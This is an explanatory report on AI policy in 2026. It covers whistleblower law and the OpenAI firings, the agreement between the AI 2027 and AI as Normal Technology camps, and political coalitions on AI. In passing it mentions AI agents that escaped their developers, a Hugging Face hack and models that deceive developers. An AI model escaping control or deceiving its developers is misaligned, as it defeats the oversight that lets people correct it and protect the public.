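Until 2024 OpenAI discouraged criticism by asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, refused, although he had nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

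Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred the developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Contracts can't forbid such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The biggest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

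LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes large gaps in the protection. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so an employee who warns of a smaller danger may not qualify. The provision covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many that is. It leaves out contractors, who often do the testing. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. LawAI also points out that the law doesn't protect people from retaliation for what their spouses report, and that spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

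The law also specifies who may receive the warning. The text on Counsel Stack lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem, but not journalists, social media or outside safety organisations.

At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors and set a lower threshold for danger. Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face hack and warned the government.

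### The departures of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February 2026. More departures followed in late summer. Benton and Josh Engels, of Google DeepMind, went to METR. Bilal Chughtai left DeepMind saying that humanity might be running out of time, according to Free Press Journal. Coxon left the industry two months before his shares were due to vest and only a week after he had moved from training models to safety research.

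Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower, because he revealed no company secrets and said in public only what researchers say in private. His colleagues seem to have agreed. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", in messages quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Others then spoke up under their own names without resigning. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, helped announce a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and urged people who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

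There is some evidence that the companies were responding to employees' concerns before Coxon said anything. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training to investigate their escaped agents. According to Nolan, this was partly because of the July petition by employees. Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation. Resignations give a biased picture of how companies treat dissent, because people who win an argument at work have no reason to write about it when they leave.

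However, OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, when those concerns were at their height. Executives evidently knew about the fears. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Raising a danger internally can alert executives, but it can't stop their competitors. The Irish Times reports that companies feared falling behind China, and that they might break competition law if they agreed among themselves to pause. Going public made sense for Coxon's main complaint, the race itself, because only governments or several companies together could do much about it.

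David Robinson's resignation is stronger evidence that internal channels failed. Robinson spent more than three years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its main safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. After leaving, he wrote that the company rushed from one launch to the next without enough care, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. OpenAI could have changed that on its own, and few people were better placed than Robinson to ask for the change. The company replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and it had just cancelled the release of one model, Astra 6.1.

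### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 11 September Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, including in work with an outside evaluator, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

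In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three fired researchers denied acting outside their jobs. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and they wrote that the company's policies for such work were "being developed in real time". Balesni had been talking with other companies about limits on AI systems whose reasoning people can't monitor, and said senior leaders supported this. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had already asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*.

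OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, but it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge. It also told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems' reasoning, and let safety researchers talk openly. That is easy to say, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups would be a better sign.

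The lack of such rules could discourage dissent even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can protect themselves only by saying less to everyone, including the auditors. SB 53 might help a researcher who could show that OpenAI fired them for warning a manager about a catastrophic danger, but it wouldn't clearly protect a researcher who gave the same warning to METR.

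## What do opponents agree on, and has any of it been acted on?

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, is the most detailed attempt to identify what two opposing sides agree on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote for the AI 2027 side, and Narayanan and Kapoor for the *AI as Normal Technology* side. The two teams had published their rival views earlier, in the same month as each other.

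The joint essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent the workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. They were surprised to find none, although they still disagreed wildly about the long run. Carlini then drafted a list of what the two teams seemed to have in common, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

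### Eleven points

The essay uses "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper. The first five points are mostly forecasts:

1. Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it within the next decade.
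3. AI will soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of what it can do.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived by then.
5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

The other six are mostly about what companies and governments should do:

6. Nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with what people want, so developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
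7. Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
8. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test their systems, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
9. Governments should build enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
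11. Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

Some of these agreements are limited. Both sides expected AI to do well on benchmarks, but Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure real work badly, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 treats some of the same tests as important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. The two sides could predict the same result and still disagree about what it would mean, as with many of the questions in the 2023 forecasting project.

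### How the forecasts turned out

The forecast about benchmarks has largely come true, and early. The authors thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might master every benchmark in the technical reports of three leading model families of 2025, and perhaps even ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that didn't officially launch until March 2026. Leading models scored under 1 per cent on it at launch. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

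They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast has already failed for mathematics, more than two years before that date, because AI has solved famous open problems including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code to 76,000. The forecast might still hold for sciences that, unlike mathematics, depend on slow experiments.

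The two sides no longer agree on when strong AGI is likely to arrive. When the essay appeared, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, so they agreed "only barely" that it would probably not come before 2029. That December, their group moved its dates later, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported, but by April it was moving them earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

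The big change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing part of the work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. The group now puts the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. That milestone is close to the essay's definition of strong AGI, and the 2028 cutoff is a year before 2029.

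METR's estimate also counts against the idea that AI would behave normally until strong AGI arrived. The essay predicted that AI would speed up research, "but not dramatically so", because the steps it couldn't do would hold back the rest. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no such bottleneck. People can disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic, and outsiders can't check the figure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary.

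Narayanan has not adopted *AI 2027*'s position. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, he argued that his framework remains correct unless the trend breaks, for example because AI systems start improving themselves. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, but he denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

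Recent evidence supports his caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes four times out of five, the benchmarks implied lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times those at Google. This fits the essay's warning that high test scores may not carry over to messy jobs. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, even Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the fears expressed in *AI 2027*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half.

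The workshop probably found so little disagreement because it asked about a short period. In 2025 everyone there expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary, and they disagreed about what would come afterwards. One side now expects the extraordinary changes to begin in 2027, so the two teams also disagree about the near term.

### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

The policy agreement could survive this if it never depended on the forecasts. Legal scholars call such a bargain an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how people in legal disputes settle on a result, and on narrow reasons for it, without settling the principles behind it. When they get stuck on an abstract question, they move to a more specific one. Two politicians might both vote to make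 AI companies report accidents, one to expose biased software and the other to catch runaway agents.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed this method for AI policy when a shared problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. Disinformation is one of its examples, since people worried about the next election can want the same rules as people worried about whether a society could think clearly in a later AI crisis.

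Stix and Maas's most encouraging precedent comes from the Cold War. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, designed to shoot down incoming nuclear weapons. The group largely agreed on concrete goals and built links with Soviet scientists, and Stix and Maas credit it with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. This is one favourable case, though, and the two superpowers had their own reasons to sign.

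Much of the joint essay fits this pattern. The AI 2027 team wants companies to disclose how quickly their systems are improving because it fears an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to prevent one, but they think disclosure is useful either way. The case for disclosure never depended on a date, so the events of November did not weaken it, and they made it more urgent for one side.

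Other parts of the agreement depended more on the forecasts. Both sides want more research on alignment, but Narayanan and Kapoor believe that other ways of controlling AI can manage much of the risk, while the AI 2027 authors expect those controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people. The two sides can postpone that argument if strong AGI is decades away, but if it may arrive in 2028, the answer affects whether companies should be allowed to keep developing AI at all. Lifland and colleagues now call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI, ideally across the whole industry and then by international agreement. They can still support every measure on the shared list, but those measures are a much smaller part of what they want.

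Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle. People who agree without settling their reasons don't know which new question will divide them, and they often find out when somebody has to interpret a rule. Suppose an auditor reports that a new model could help criminals shut down a regional power grid. AI 2027 might favor having the government block the model's release. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably want the grid strengthened quickly, because they expect other developers to match the model within months. The essay recommends audits but doesn't specify what should happen when a system fails one.

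People who support the same rule can also disagree about how to spend the money for it. If a government hired 100 AI specialists to build "government capacity", AI 2027 would presumably support sending most of them into the few companies closest to automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor might send them to help hospitals, schools and small government agencies defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks.

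A vague agreement can hide such differences for years. Stix and Maas say the worst outcome is a slogan such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", because it discourages debate about principles and doesn't commit anyone to a policy. The joint essay is more specific. For instance, it says auditors should test systems both during training and at the end of it. The agreement also hasn't ended the argument, as the two teams have kept working on ways to measure which of their predicted futures is arriving.

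### What is law and what is only a promise

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that even the policies both sides supported would be "a huge challenge in practice". They argued that if governments couldn't manage those, there was little hope for anything more radical. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they complained that the US federal government had still taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or protection for outside researchers.

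American states and the European Union have done more. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Law | Voluntary | Proposed in the US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | California; New York from January 2027 | Some companies did this before the law | Federal rules for advanced AI |
| Incident reports | California; EU; New York from January 2027 | Disclosures beyond what the law requires | |
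| Outside audits | California requires companies to disclose any use of outside evaluators | Auditors due by 31 December under the White House accord | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Whistleblower protection | California, for some employees; EU | Companies' own policies | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Government expertise | Offices in the EU and New York | | A regulator in the Commerce Department |

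**Transparency** has been the easiest shared concern to act on. California's *SB 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and, about every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The internal assessments matter because a secret intelligence explosion would happen inside a company before it released anything.

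The law was relatively easy to pass partly because it required little that was new. According to its preamble, the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, though not consistently. The law also lets developers decide what their plans contain. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply by following a weak plan. Governor Newsom signed the law two months before the joint essay appeared, so the law was not a result of the essay.

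Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe and justify the cuts and keep the full version for five years. The dispute over METR's report shows how much such exceptions can matter, although that report was voluntary and not required by SB 53. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the missing evidence could have helped competitors speed up their AI research. Someone who fears an AI race might accept that reason and still want to know whether the race is speeding up.

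The rules on reporting accidents have gaps too. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face hack, so OpenAI could argue that it wouldn't have to report a similar incident. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties, but the usual deadline is 72 hours.

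The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face hack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the reporting duty with the law's purpose in mind. It cites the June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as another example of the risk.

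**Outside audits** have proved harder to secure. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the federal government that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know those standards.

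Until then, outsiders can see only what companies choose to show them. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic preparing the November report, and Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to its employees'. OpenAI has announced that it will also let some outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. This is more access than most auditors had a year earlier. But Mother Jones points out that the companies still decide whether to grant it, and some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

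**Whistleblower protection** is law in California, but it covers only some employees, and only when they report catastrophic risks to certain people. Employers must give staff written notice of the law every year and ask them to acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure reporting channel but is critical overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. By January 2027 the state's attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblowers' reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, which should give the public some evidence of whether people use the channel.

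Of the proposals both sides support, **government expertise** is the least developed in the United States, for reasons that have little to do with either side's forecasts. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor blame decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to veto decisions. Building expertise takes money, staff and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. They think this makes drastic measures tempting even to people who would prefer ordinary policymaking.

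Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress to fill the gap, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced AI. They would also let the government block dangerous models, a power the joint essay's authors never agreed on.

### What the shared list leaves out

The most important question missing from the list is whether governments should be able to stop an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for AI companies and compulsory approval of each new model. They argue that such controls punish people who make a tool instead of those who misuse it. They also argue that the controls soon fail, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government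 would need ever wider powers over what people may build and publish.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, and give as an example the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Software makers responded by paying people who found flaws, testing code automatically and fixing it faster, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage. They also accept that testing AI models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

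Lifland and colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, can reply that patching works only while people can keep up with the attacker. They believe that companies are not on course to align an AI that surpasses human researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. In August 2026 some of them published proposals for slowing AI development in the United States, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, according to the AI Futures Project. Whether resilience could be enough depends on how capable AI becomes, so this policy dispute does follow from the forecasts.

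The two teams also disagree about how much to prepare for dangers that nobody has yet seen. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 side objects to putting "speculative" risks in a separate, lower-priority category. A shared list of useful measures can't settle this disagreement, because somebody still has to decide which measures to fund first.

Discrimination, fraud, surveillance and workers' rights don't appear among the essay's policies either. SB 53 has the same gap, since a developer that found its model rejecting job applicants because of their race wouldn't have to report it as a critical safety incident. Narayanan and Kapoor had spent years exposing harmful AI products in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, but by the time of the joint essay they had renamed it and moved on to AI's medium-term future. Nobody on either team represented the AI ethics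 camp, and people like Gebru and Bender might have wanted a different list of policies.

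## Do coalitions across the camps work?

Since 2025, people who fear AI for very different reasons have campaigned together in American politics. Teachers' unions, evangelical leaders and a former adviser to Donald Trump have signed the same documents as computer scientists who fear extinction. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, organised three of the best-known efforts: a statement against superintelligence, a declaration of principles and a day of speeches in Washington. An earlier fight in Congress over state laws is the only one of the four campaigns in which the allies clearly got what they asked for.

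### The fight to keep state AI laws

In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senate rules keep most non-budgetary policy out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the ban a condition for getting extra federal broadband money. The ban's supporters considered it essential for competing with China.

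Opposition to the moratorium was unusually mixed. It included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safety laws, helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups. Cheddar reported that the conservative activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for technology monopolists.

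Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed, and she joined Democrats in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

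The vote count overstates how strongly senators felt. If Tillis cast the only vote against, Cruz must have voted to delete his own measure, presumably because it had already lost. The governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers, and might have objected without any alliance. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, thinks the industry's supporters in the White House didn't fight hard for the ban because they could see it would lose once people noticed it. If he is right, the allies faced weaker opposition than they thought, though Davis remembers David Sacks and others putting heavy pressure on Trump.

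They have also had to keep fighting. Later in 2025 Trump pressed Congress to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill, and Republicans took it out again. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation crediting parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers for the removal. That December Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws, which did not need Congress's approval.

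### A statement with royals and Nobel laureates

The statement of October 2025, which Tegmark used to sort safety researchers into two sides, called for a ban on superintelligence until it had scientific and public backing. Hinton and Bannon both signed it, as did the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, Meghan Markle, five Nobel laureates and the Pope's adviser on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* described Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, as one of the most notable signatories. In a poll the organisers released, 30 per cent of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent said it should wait until someone had confirmed it was safe.

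No ban followed. The White House's head of science policy had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley had ignored the institute's request for a pause in 2023. Most of these people gave up very little by signing, and none of them could impose a ban. But the wording survived in the declaration that the institute published five months later, which includes the same demand with the same two conditions.

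### What ninety people agreed on in New Orleans

In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else the institute had invited. Conservative academics and church leaders sat beside trade unionists. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had seen companies dominate such meetings before. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that 94 per cent of those present approved even the least popular position in the final document.

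*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* came out on 4 March. It has 33 principles, though news reports based on AFP counted 34. They cover human control, concentrated power, family life and childhood, personal liberty, and companies' responsibility for harm. Some are specific. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for the risk of increasing suicidal thoughts, and executives could face criminal penalties for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Others would be hard to oppose, such as the principle that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly".

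Its backers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. They also included Bannon and Meredith Whittaker, who had earlier criticised the attention given to extinction. By late 2026, more than 900 individuals and 313 organisations had signed it.

The coalition is broad, but signing doesn't commit anyone to all 33 principles. The Future of Life Institute says signatories "agree with the spirit of" them. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union movement, added a separate statement with eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. It also warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable. The organisers chose who came to New Orleans, so the 94 per cent approval partly reflects who they invited.

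Supporters could also describe the declaration in their own terms. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a campaign page, presents it as a revolt against billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In the organisers' announcement, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies backed the declaration as a defence of the family against a "transhumanist project". An incompletely theorised agreement is meant to allow this, but it works less well if supporters have different measures in mind.

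The results so far are modest. The institute spent up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. Five days after the declaration appeared, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. An organisation that became famous for warning about extinction is thus giving practical help with a present harm, though the institute and the state must have arranged this before the declaration came out.

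Trump was harder to persuade. In May, Bannon and more than 60 other MAGA supporters asked him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. That week he backed away from an executive order on AI after technology billionaires lobbied him, Fortune reported.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon's resignation. Nearly 300 people filled a hotel ballroom, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Bernie Sanders spoke first and Bannon followed. The other speakers included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, the head of the teachers' union, and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

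Sanders and Bannon agreed that a few rich men had too much power over AI and that the government was doing too little about it, but they agreed on little else. Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause advanced AI until scientists had written safety rules. Bannon told the same audience that "this is not legislation; this has to be executive action", Scripps News reported. He wanted to pressure Trump, who had called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" the day before.

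Sanders and Bannon wanted incompatible policies on China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from China and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. A president could hardly do both, since a treaty would require inspections, shared information and some trust.

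Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month. The bill, which has not become law, would also outlaw AI systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. Blackburn and Roy had appeared at the same event as Sanders, but that didn't commit them to his bill.

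Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the day after the assembly, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). The speeches may have encouraged her, but so may Coxon's warning or the calls for a slowdown that Amodei and Altman had made only days earlier. That month the White House reached a voluntary accord with the companies, although Sanders had asked for binding rules and rejected voluntary standards.

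### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress seven weeks later, and many of them had campaigned against the technology industry. The evidence doesn't support treating this as a success for the coalition.

As a charity, the Future of Life Institute can't endorse candidates. Most of the AI money came from two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Amodei and other safety advocates fund Public First, which wants stricter rules. Marc Andreessen and other investors back Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their records shortly after the vote:

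| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for Bores | $8 million against Bores |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. The two networks fought directly over Bores, who had written New York's AI law. He lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law.

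White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races. Of the 12 that had been decided, the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine, and over 70 per cent of the money in those races had gone to losers. That is a bad return, but much of the money came from the crypto industry. In South Carolina, a group close to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator, Darline Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. A national swing to the Democrats explains much of this. Industry money failed to stop the swing, but that doesn't mean it caused it.

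AI as an issue probably helped some Democrats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how winning candidates for governor of Texas and senator from Ohio used voters' unease about data centres. But the declaration doesn't mention data centres, and residents had been fighting them without its help. AI also ranked eleventh among voters' issues before the election.

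The industry's critics were not all on the same side either. In a North Carolina primary, a Public First PAC spent more than $1.6 million helping sitting Democratic congresswoman Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger. People who want to restrain AI companies may disagree about nearly everything else a member of Congress votes on, so they may support opposing candidates in an election.

### Is it easier to block than to build?

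A group can oppose a proposal together if everyone in it dislikes that proposal. To pass a law together, they all have to like the same alternative. The scores below are invented. They show how much three allies might like four proposals, compared with leaving the law as it is:

| Proposal | Parents' group | Trade union | China hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop states regulating AI | −3 | −2 | −1 |
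| Agree a pause with China | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Cut China off from American AI | 0 | −1 | +3 |
| Test chatbots before release | +3 | +1 | +1 |

The union, the parents and the China hawk can all fight the ban on state laws without discussing anything else. The hawk would leave if the union and the parents asked for a treaty, and the union would leave if the hawk demanded a break with China. Only chatbot testing benefits all three.

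Coalitions across the camps seem to be better at blocking policies than at building them. The allies who defended state laws won, while Sanders and Bannon left the assembly with opposite plans. But four episodes are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in other ways too. Leaving state laws alone required nothing new of anyone, whereas a ban on superintelligence would stop some of the world's richest companies from doing what their investors are paying for. It is also easier to stop a law than to pass one in the American system, because a bill normally has to get through both houses and past the president.

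It would be fairer to compare blocking with passing a small remedy, which is sometimes easy. In May 2025, six weeks before the 99 to 1 vote, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which targets fake intimate images and had support from both parties. The record suggests that blocking is easier than agreeing on an ambitious remedy, but it doesn't rule out allies with different politics passing smaller ones.

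Blocking has its own weakness, because allies never have to say what they would accept instead. Peter Salib, a legal adviser to the Center for AI Safety, opposed the ban on state laws but didn't think state regulation was "some unalloyed good". Salib told S&P Global that one good set of laws would be better than 50, but that the ban didn't offer one.

An opponent might split the alliance by offering strong federal rules on advanced AI in exchange for overriding other state laws. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have written the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and overridden many other state laws in return. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe might take that deal. A parents' group that stood to lose a state law on chatbots would have good reason to refuse it. According to Transformer's survey,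 none of the three main proposals in Congress in early December would override stronger state laws, so the alliance does not face that choice for now.

### Arguments for a broad movement

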